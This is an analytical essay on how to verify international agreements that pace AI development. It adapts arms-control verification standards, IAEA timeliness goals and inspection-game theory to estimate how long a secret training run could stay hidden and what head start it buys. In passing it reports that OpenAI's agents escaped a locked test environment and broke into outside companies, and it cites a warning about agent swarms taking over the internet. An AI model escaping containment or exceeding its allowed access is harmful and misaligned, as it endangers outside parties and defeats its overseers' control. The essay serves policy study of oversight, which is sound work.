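# Detection delay and the payoff of cheating on AI agreements: when is verification adequate?

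## The test: detecting a significant violation in time to respond

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Most of the theory comes from nuclear arms control, where the question has usually been whether a government would discover a serious breach early enough to respond effectively. The same question now arises for proposals to slow or cap the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that secretly breaks such an agreement gains a head start, and its value depends on how long the secret lasts and what the other parties can still do once they know.

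Suppose two AI companies, A and B, agree to slow down from the first of January. B keeps its public products within the agreed limits but goes on training a stronger model for its own use. At the end of May an engineer leaves B and tells A. A's managers spend the summer confirming the story, deciding what to do and restarting their own projects. They are back at full speed by the end of August, eight months after the violation began. If B gained only a model that writes slightly better software, A has lost little and will catch up. If B used the new model to automate its own research and its lead is now growing, A found out too late. And if the companies made the agreement because models of that kind are hard to control, B's model has been a danger for months, whichever company is ahead.

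### What an agreement could limit

Developers produce a large model in a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. People in the field call the computing power used "compute". They measure a training run by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The convenient unit for stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

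An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. A violator with only 10,000 would need nearly ten months for the same run, so the number of chips a party can hide directly affects how long a run takes.

An agreement could cap the FLOP in any one training run, or the number of chips a party may use for training. It could also limit how much of the research for its next system a developer lets AI do, or require a period of safety testing before a new model goes into use. For each of these limits, it matters whether the rule covers internal models or only deployed ones. A rival can test a model on the day it is released to customers or the public, but an internal model can write code and run experiments for months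 without any outsider seeing its output. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to what company B did.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

Proposals to pause or slow AI date from at least 2023, but in the summer of 2026 they came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In this debate, pacing means holding development to the speed at which safety work advances, and racing means developing at full speed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

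Accounts differ on how many people signed because the list kept growing. It had 1,134 names on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the statement's own page at one point listed 1,171. The total had passed 1,200 a day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and was 1,273 on 30 July (Le360, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*).

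The signatories complained that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, although both would prefer that the deal held. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work.

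In mid-September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and the OpenAI incident suggested to him that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, might take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, rather than a halt to training. The first step was to place evaluators inside each company with the access of an employee. He called this the key step for making any commitment verifiable and committed Anthropic to it at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on pace, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as compliance can be verified.

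Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was by then winning that race, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection also matters for verification, because an agreement that freezes everyone's position suits the company in front and so gives the companies behind it more reason to cheat.

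Governments have taken only modest steps so far. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", which hardly limits the speed of development. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also applauded the White House for its steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not cap training, but one government might use such a channel to raise a suspicion with the other.

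### From "adequate" to "effective"

American governments argued for four decades about how much verification is enough. In 1950 President Truman wanted foolproof on-site inspection, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By the 1970s satellites could count missile launchers, and the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations asked only that the SALT agreements with the Soviet Union, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, be "adequately" verifiable.

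The reasoning behind that word was what Krass (1985), in *Verification*, calls a "double bind". In the version given by Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, small-scale cheating might escape notice but would change so little that it would hardly be worth the political risk. Any cheating large enough that it could affect the military balance would be detected in time for the United States to act. This argument rested on the belief that when both sides already have very large nuclear arsenals, a marginal addition makes no military difference.

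The Reagan administration changed its standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Dewey describes this as a stricter test that emphasized inspectors on the ground, and reports that the administration had judged the verification provisions of SALT II and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty ineffective. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, said the administration wanted negotiators to choose strategically important limits and then work out how to verify them, instead of considering only what satellites could see. The provisions would still have to reveal real threats in a timely manner, but they would also have to make ambiguous situations less likely.

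Krass thought the new word "little more than a semantic and symbolic device". He was right on the central point, since Rostow's account, like Brown's, includes timely detection of a real military threat. But he underrated the practical change. Tolerance for small and ambiguous breaches fell, and demand for inspectors rose. Under the 1987 INF treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, American inspectors continuously monitored a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. No SALT agreement had provided for such monitoring.

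Paul Nitze, a former ambassador and arms negotiator, gave the standard its best-known form at the Senate hearings on the INF treaty. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes it from a 1992 Senate report. Nitze said that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would be able to detect this "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". He was defining the Reagan administration's term, but his definition was almost the same as the test of the 1970s.

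Nitze's definition does not cover violations too small to matter, and it does not specify how certain detection must be. It requires a response that cancels the violator's gain, but not one that punishes the violator. In 1992, when the Senate was considering the START treaty on long-range weapons, Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition to the Senate and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This addition is sensible because a party can commit a large violation through a series of small ones.

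Krass had already reached almost the same standard from outside government. In a 1985 study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, he concluded that almost forty years of experience supported only one workable criterion, the ability to "detect militarily significant violations in time to make an appropriate response". He argued in part that treating every irregularity as serious strains a verification system, because monitors raise more false alarms and the resulting accusations use up the political goodwill on which a treaty depends. He also thought that disputes about verification are often disputes about military doctrine, that is, about which advantages matter.

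The case of a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia shows that whether a detection delay is acceptable can depend on the military significance of the violation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required radars of this type to stand on the edge of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built this one hundreds of miles inland. Dewey writes that it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it, and he counts it among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calls it a clear-cut violation but not a militarily significant one, because it would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. They disagree about the radar's significance, not the length of the delay. The delay did no harm if Hafemeister is right, because the radar brought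 no military benefit for a response to deny, but it may have been far too long if Dewey is right.

### The standard as an inequality

Nitze's formula compares lengths of time, and three of them are enough to state it. The detection lag runs from the start of a violation until another party has evidence of it. The response time runs from that evidence until a response takes effect. The time to significance runs from the start of the violation until it is large enough to change the parties' relative position, or to create the danger that the agreement was there to prevent. Verification is adequate when

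detection lag + response time ≤ time to significance.

In the example of the two companies, detection took five months and the response took three more. If B needed a year of secret work to gain a decisive lead, A's response came with four months to spare. If B needed only six months, the response came two months late, even though the engineer came forward a month before B gained that lead.

Response time is easy to underestimate because much of it passes before anyone acts. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering information, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether the other party has complied. After the information is gathered, someone still has to decide whether the activity is illegal and what to do about it. Ifft thinks the response is probably the weakest part of verification regimes,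 and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

Some of the delay is deliberate. In the SIPRI study, Krass wanted the parties to take every ambiguity to a joint commission of experts and to make no charge of a violation until the commission had finished. This is a good way to rule out false alarms, but every week it takes makes the inequality harder to satisfy. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a commission, and Dewey complained that it had achieved little on the American charges while Washington argued over how to answer the violations.

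The time to significance depends on how fast the violator cheats. Krass discusses a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. Its proponents would have called it adequately verifiable if monitors could detect, with reasonable probability, secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. A violator adding 1% of the stockpile a year, which Krass reckoned was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, would take ten years to reach that threshold. One adding 5% a year would reach it in two, but would need a plant five times as large, which would be harder to hide.

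Company B faces the same choice. With 100,000 undeclared chips, it finishes its run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month but has to conceal a huge data centre. With 10,000, it needs nearly ten months but has only a tenth as many chips to conceal. The inequality therefore has to hold for every route that a violator might plausibly take. An agreement that is safe against a fast, conspicuous project may still fail against a slower one that could stay hidden for a year.

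No one knows the detection lag in advance, either. Even if it averages five months, there could be a one-in-ten chance that it lasts a year or more. The parties have to decide how bad a case to guard against, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

During the Cold War, violations would have taken a long time to become significant, at least for those who accepted the doctrine behind "adequate", because large arsenals absorbed small changes. The same may not be true of AI. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a small head start could grow with time. And if his warning in September about agents able to take over the internet within six to twelve months was even roughly correct, a lag as long as the one at Krasnoyarsk would be far too long.

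### Responding in time and making cheating unprofitable

Verification is adequate if the parties that keep the agreement can respond to a violation in time, and it deters if a party considering a violation does not expect to gain from it. The two are easy to confuse, because a response that denies a violator its benefit also removes much of the motive. But they can require different chances of detection. Krass gives the example of a nuclear test ban, where a government that wants assurance might insist on a 90% chance of detecting a secret test, while a 30% chance might deter a government tempted to hold one.

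Analysts disagree about how well detection deters violations. Dewey writes that American officials in the 1970s assumed the mere possibility of discovery was enough. He thought the Soviet record had proved them wrong, because Moscow had faced almost no political or military penalty for its violations and had kept committing them. Krass concluded in the SIPRI study that verification deters secret violations of military importance but has little effect on a party that stretches ambiguous provisions to test the other side. On either account, discovery deters only if the violator faces consequences.

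Companies A and B can show how adequacy and deterrence differ. In this example, A always learns of a violation after five months and needs another three to respond. The sums of money are invented.

| | Pact with a small penalty | Pact with a large penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to significance | 12 months | 6 months |
| Detection lag + response time | 8 months | 8 months |
| Can A respond in time? | Yes | No |
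| What B gains and keeps by cheating | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| What B pays on discovery | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Does cheating pay? | Yes, by $1 billion | No, B loses $10 billion |

With the small penalty, A is back at full speed before B can gain a decisive lead, so verification is adequate. B still cheats, because the revenue and know-how from eight months of extra work are worth more to it than the fine, and A's response does not take them away. With the large penalty, A would respond two months too late to stop B from gaining a decisive lead, so verification is inadequate. B keeps to the agreement anyway, because it would lose more by cheating than it could gain. The large penalty deters B only if someone could still collect the $20 billion after B had pulled decisively ahead of its rivals.

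The large penalty also deters a company only if it does this sum correctly. B's managers may think that no one will find out, or that their rivals are already cheating. Or the company may be so close to bankruptcy that no fine would deter it. In each case B cheats, and A's only protection is to respond in time.

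## Step one: how long a violation takes to matter

The six and twelve months that company B needed for a decisive lead were assumptions. Parties to a real agreement would have to estimate the time to significance, and nuclear inspectors have long made numerical estimates of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that governments do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. To plan its inspections, it needs to know how much missing material would matter and how quickly a government could turn that material into a bomb.

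### How nuclear inspectors set the clock

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the amount that matters a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a government might be able to build a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for the material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

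The agency then estimates a conversion time, the time a government would need to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb. The table lists the current estimates alongside the agency's traditional timeliness goals, which were the deadlines by which inspectors aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity.

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
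| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Less enriched uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Plutonium in used fuel takes one to three months to convert, so inspectors aim to detect its loss within three months. Less enriched uranium takes up to twelve months, so the goal is one year. The one-month goal rounds up conversion times of one to three weeks. That is too long for pure metal, because a government could finish its weapon components about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline.

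In setting the conversion times, the agency pessimistically assumes that the government has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the process with dummy components, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Inspectors therefore do not have to guess how far secret preparations have gone. The rule allows longer detection times in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

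The rule is still too generous under the inequality in the previous section. A detection goal as long as the conversion time leaves no time to respond except the days a government would spend moving the material and assembling the weapon. Negotiators who borrow the method for AI should subtract the response time first. If a violation takes twelve months to matter and a response takes three, the longest acceptable detection lag is nine months.

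### Which stage of an AI violation counts

The IAEA divides each route to a bomb into steps. For example, a government might divert used fuel from a declared store, extract the plutonium, and convert it to metal at a secret site. A secret AI project would also have steps, starting with obtaining chips. The violator could hide a whole shipment at once or hold back a few chips at a time. The IAEA plans for both patterns with nuclear material and calls them abrupt and protracted diversion.

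The project then pretrains a model, training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Next, in post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software. They do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Finally, the violator uses the model, for instance in research, cyberattacks or products.

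A stock of hidden chips large enough for a forbidden training run is the closest equivalent to a significant quantity of plutonium, but it is a weaker sign of danger. The same chips could serve an existing model to ordinary customers, and nobody's position changes until someone uses them to train a new model. The last stage, by contrast, comes too late to be a good marker. A finished model is a file, so staff can copy it to other machines in hours and put thousands of copies to work at once. By the time rivals notice an advantage, there may be little left to prevent.

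The best cutoff for when a violation starts to matter is the end of post-training, when the violator first has a working model well beyond the agreed limit. An agreement meant to keep dangerous models from existing might set the cutoff earlier. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, so a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

Inspectors should start counting when the violator's hidden chips are ready to run. Following the IAEA's example, they would assume that the violator has already built its data centre, collected its data and debugged its code. The violation would then take little longer to matter than the training itself takes. This method does not work for a rule that limits how much research AI may do, because a developer can break such a rule with a model it already has. That violation begins to matter as soon as the research speeds up.

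### How long a training run takes

The length of a run follows from a simple division:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × effective speed per chip).

A chip's effective speed is lower than its rated speed because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

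Researchers disagree about how many FLOP would be too many for a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that set a strict cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the cap at 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10²⁷. The table gives the time a violator would need to reach each cap.

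| Strict cap | Proposal | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 3 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 8 years | 9.5 months | 58 days |

These times depend heavily on the effective speed. Chips spread across several small sites would be slower, because they would exchange results over ordinary network links. Training at lower numerical precision would be faster, because an H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers. If it ran at 50% of that rate, every time in the table would shrink by 60%, and the 29 days in the middle row would become 12.

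A low cap gives early warning, even though 10,000 chips can break the lowest cap in the table in three days, because exceeding a cap is not yet a significant violation. Suppose that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, which those chips would reach after 289 days. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the run is illegal from the third day, and the other parties have more than nine months to find and stop it. If the cap were 10²⁶, the same run would be lawful until the day it became dangerous. The IAEA gets a similar early warning by monitoring uranium that a government would need up to a year to turn into a weapon.

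Several of the proposals also limit the number or speed of chips, which directly lengthens the run. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which their agreement starts to require approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would cap a computing cluster at 10¹⁹ operations a second and Aguirre at 10²⁰. If these are rated speeds, they correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster at the lower limit would need eight years to reach the 10²⁷ cap in the same proposal, and one at the higher limit would need nine and a half months. A violator training in secret at a declared site could not go faster without also breaking the speed limit, which inspectors can check by counting chips.

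Companies publish little about how long their largest runs last. A forum user, gw (2026), says in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates are usually three to four months, which is weak evidence but gives a sense of scale. In 100 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ but is only about a thirtieth of 10²⁷. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, a violator could pass 10²⁷ well within a run of normal length.

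### From run time to head start

Run time shows when a forbidden model could exist. It does not show how far ahead the violator would be, because parties that keep the agreement may also be making progress, only more slowly. The head start is the difference in speed multiplied by the delay:

head start = (violator's speed − compliant speed) × delay.

A violator's gain is the difference between its speed and its rivals' speed, multiplied by the delay, which is the detection lag plus the response time. Both speeds are fractions of frontier speed, the speed at which the leading developers advance when they are racing, so the gain is in months of frontier progress. If a hidden project moves at 20% of frontier speed while its rivals keep to an agreed 10%, after a year it has gained 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months.

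A stricter agreement makes the same hidden project more valuable. The project would have gained 2.4 months in the year if its rivals had stopped altogether, but nothing if the agreement had let them move at 20% speed. The formula also assumes that everyone starts level, whereas a project that begins six months behind the leaders has to make up those six months before it has any lead.

How fast compliant developers progress depends on what the agreement limits. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model, before post-training, predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for loss as a measure that developers could compare and use as a basis for shared safety standards. Progress would continue under such a limit, because developers could keep improving their post-training.

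Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast AI would keep improving under a limit on pretraining loss. He predicted the scores of 19 reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability, from each model's pretraining loss and release date. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026, and anyone can download their weights. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. Progress under a limit on loss would therefore continue at about 52% of its full rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that this may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a cap has made post-training their main way to improve.

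Suppose companies A and B agree to such a limit. A keeps to it and advances at half speed, while B secretly breaks it and advances at full speed. Over the eight months before A's response takes effect, B gains four months of frontier progress on A. How much that matters depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A secret gain of six months would then have erased the American lead or doubled it, depending on which side cheated, so six months is a reasonable figure to try for a decisive lead.

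The time to significance is the decisive lead divided by the difference in speed. For B, this is 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months, so A responds in time. For the hidden project that moves at 20% against 10%, it is 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, or five years.

### What shortens the time

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training with the methods and data of 2025 took about a forty-fourth of the computation needed in 2019, an improvement of nearly 1.9 times a year.

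At that rate, a violator with 10,000 chips would do better not to start the eight-year run in the table. If it waited six years for better methods, it could train an equally capable model in 65 days and finish well over a year sooner. This is because a run commits a developer to the methods available when it starts. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, a project with a fixed stock of chips and a deadline gets the most from a run of length *T* = 1/*g*, which maximizes *T* × e^(−*gT*). With growth of 1.9 times a year, *g* is about 0.63 and the best length is about 19 months. In that time, 10,000 chips would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

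A fixed cap therefore allows increasingly capable models. To keep excluding models of the same capability, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ in less than four years. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that thresholds will have to fall, so a violation will need fewer and fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would try to slow this decline by restricting research on training methods as well as training itself.

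Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest proposed cap, and the gains may differ at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help more as training grows. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that activates only part of a model at a time might save 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If that is typical, a violator with a few dozen chips would benefit little from advances at the frontier, but one with 10,000 chips could benefit more because it could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

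A violator may not need a new pretraining run to get a more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

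This matters for a cap on pretraining, whether the parties measure it in FLOP or in loss. Responding for Anthropic to Pachocki's proposal, Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although it has its own alignment problems. Scher and colleagues propose a separate post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 chips would reach in seven hours. Computing time would hardly slow a violator that starts from a lawful model. Devising tasks that teach the model something new takes longer, though AI can increasingly help with that.

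### The same delay now buys a larger lead

Along with his proposal, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In the eight months that company A needs to detect B's violation and respond, a developer at the new pace would reduce its loss by about 0.10, which would have taken nearly five years at the old pace.

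B's lead would not necessarily be seven times as large, because the drop in loss may overstate the change in what models can do. On 5 December METR published a research note on why two indexes of capability show no such break in their trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. gw thinks the jump reflects OpenAI's own history, in which the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once.

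METR's estimate of how fast capabilities are advancing at Anthropic is a better guide to the size of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found progress since October 2025 to be about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

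Even doubling the speed of progress changes the result for A and B. Suppose the decisive lead is still six months of progress at the old pace, but both companies now move twice as fast. B then reaches that lead in six months instead of twelve, and A's response after eight months comes too late. At the low end of METR's range, B needs a little over nine months, so A still responds in time. At the high end, B needs four months and reaches its lead a month before A learns of the violation.

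How fast progress continues depends on what caused the speed-up. nostalgebraist (2024), in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which had sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier. On this account, the pace of progress at each company roughly doubled once and then held steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this, since three of its four measures show an acceleration around the time that reasoning models appeared. Other evidence favours METR's explanation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's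 output. A company's overall progress could still speed up by less, because its experiments also need chips.

If AI is driving the speed-up, B's lead could grow faster over time, because a better internal model would do better research. The head-start formula assumes a constant difference in speed, so it would then underestimate the lead. Suppose B starts at the original pace, gaining half a month every month, and each month of lead raises its speed by a twelfth of frontier speed (an invented figure). After *t* years B's lead is 0.5 × (e^*t* − 1) years, which reaches six months when *t* is 0.69. The time to significance falls from twelve months to 8.3, and A's response arrives about ten days before then.

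If nostalgebraist is right, the parties could allow for the doubling once and then keep the longest acceptable detection lag fixed, but if METR is right, they would have to keep shortening it, using measurements of research speed that so far only the developers can supply.

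## Step two: how long a violation stays hidden

In the example of a twelve-month violation and a three-month response, the other parties need evidence within nine months. An employee might talk in the second week, or a hidden data centre might run for years, so the parties have to estimate how likely a violation is to stay secret for nine months.

### What regular inspections achieve

Suppose inspectors visit a site every τ months, and each visit has the same chance *p* of exposing a violation that is under way. On average they will need 1/*p* visits. If the violator starts just after a visit, the inspectors take a full interval to return each time, and the average lag is

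τ/*p*.

If the violator starts at a random moment, the next visit is on average only half an interval away. The average lag is then

τ(1/*p* − 1/2).

If inspectors visit every three months and have a 50% chance of detecting a violation each time, a violation that starts just after a visit stays hidden for six months on average, and one that starts at a random time stays hidden for four and a half. A violator that knows the schedule will start the day after the inspectors leave, so the parties should plan for six months.

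Half of all such violations remain undetected after the first visit, a quarter after the second and an eighth after the third. The cumulative chance of detection first exceeds 90% at the fourth visit, in month twelve. The number of visits needed to reach 90% is ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the chance that a single visit detects the violation.

The share of violations that stay hidden past the nine-month limit matters more than the average lag. Although the average is six months, one violation in eight would still be secret after the visit in month nine, and the response to it would come too late. Early discoveries in other cases do not make up for this. Company A gains little by catching company B in month three instead of month six, because it can respond in time either way. But if it learns of the violation in month fifteen, B has already held a decisive lead for three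 months.

Schedules with the same average lag can differ widely in that share. In each row of the table, the violator starts just after a visit and the average is six months.

| Schedule | Time to at least 90% detection | Still hidden after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months, certain to succeed | 6 months | 0% |
| Every 3 months, 50% chance | 12 months | 12.5% |
| Every month, 1-in-6 chance | 13 months | 19% |

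If the average is the same, a few thorough inspections are better than many superficial ones.

The formulas also assume that visits succeed or fail independently, which is often wrong. Inspectors who miss a violation because they never enter the right building will miss it again next time. Suppose each visit has a 60% chance of exposing a violation if it is among the easier 80% to find, but only a 10% chance if it is among the other 20%. The first visit still succeeds half the time, but the average lag rises from six months to ten, and the time to 90% detection rises from twelve months to twenty-one. Each clean report also makes it more likely that any violation under way is one that inspectors rarely find.

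### Why surprise helps, and when it does not

A violator that can predict the next inspection can plan around it. Game theorists have studied which dates an inspector should choose when the violator wants to stay hidden as long as possible. This work dates back to the 1960s and has mostly focused on nuclear inspections.

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe the best-known version, which Diamond solved in 1982. An inspection at the end of the year is certain to expose any violation. The inspector may make one extra visit before then, which is certain to expose any violation already under way. If she announces that she will come at midyear, the violator can start on 1 January or just after she leaves, and either way the violation stays hidden for six months. If she picks the date at random, the violator cannot be sure of avoiding her.

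Diamond found the best way to choose the date at random. With time *t* measured as a fraction of the year, the probability that the inspector has already visited should be ln(1/(1 − *t*)). This reaches 100% when *t* is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63, so she always comes before late August. A later visit would be of little use, because a violation that starts in autumn has only a few months to run before the final inspection. Under this strategy, a violation stays hidden for an average of 1/*e* of a year, or 4.4 months, whenever it starts before the cutoff. The advantage of random dates over fixed ones grows with the number of visits.

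| Extra visits in the year | Longest lag with evenly spaced, known dates | Expected lag with Diamond's random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 months |

With many visits, the random schedule cuts the lag almost in half. The inspector uses a single random number to set all the dates, with one visit in each of several successive parts of the year, so she never leaves a long gap by chance.

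Diamond's violator must choose a starting date in advance and does not notice the visits. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, studied a violator that sees each visit and can start as soon as the inspector leaves. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, analysed a close variant with two visits and found that the inspector's best dates were the same in both games and were not random. If no visit misses a violation or raises a false alarm, those dates divide the year into equal thirds, and the lag is back to four months. If each visit misses a violation half the time, the inspector should come earlier, after three months and again after six, because a violation she misses may run until the end of the year. The expected lag is then six months.

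Surprise therefore helps most with checks that the violator cannot observe, such as satellite photographs or a random sample of computer records. It helps less with visits to a data centre, because the staff know when inspectors have come and gone.

Surprise also helps less when inspectors are likely to miss the violation. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extended Diamond's one-visit game to inspections that can fail. By their formula, a surprise visit that misses half of all violations and never raises a false alarm leaves an expected lag of 7.3 months. The same visit on the best fixed date would leave eight months. Surprise therefore shortens the lag by about three weeks, compared with seven when the visit is certain to detect the violation. An agreement with weak inspections would gain more from improving them than from hiding their dates.

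### How long past violations lasted

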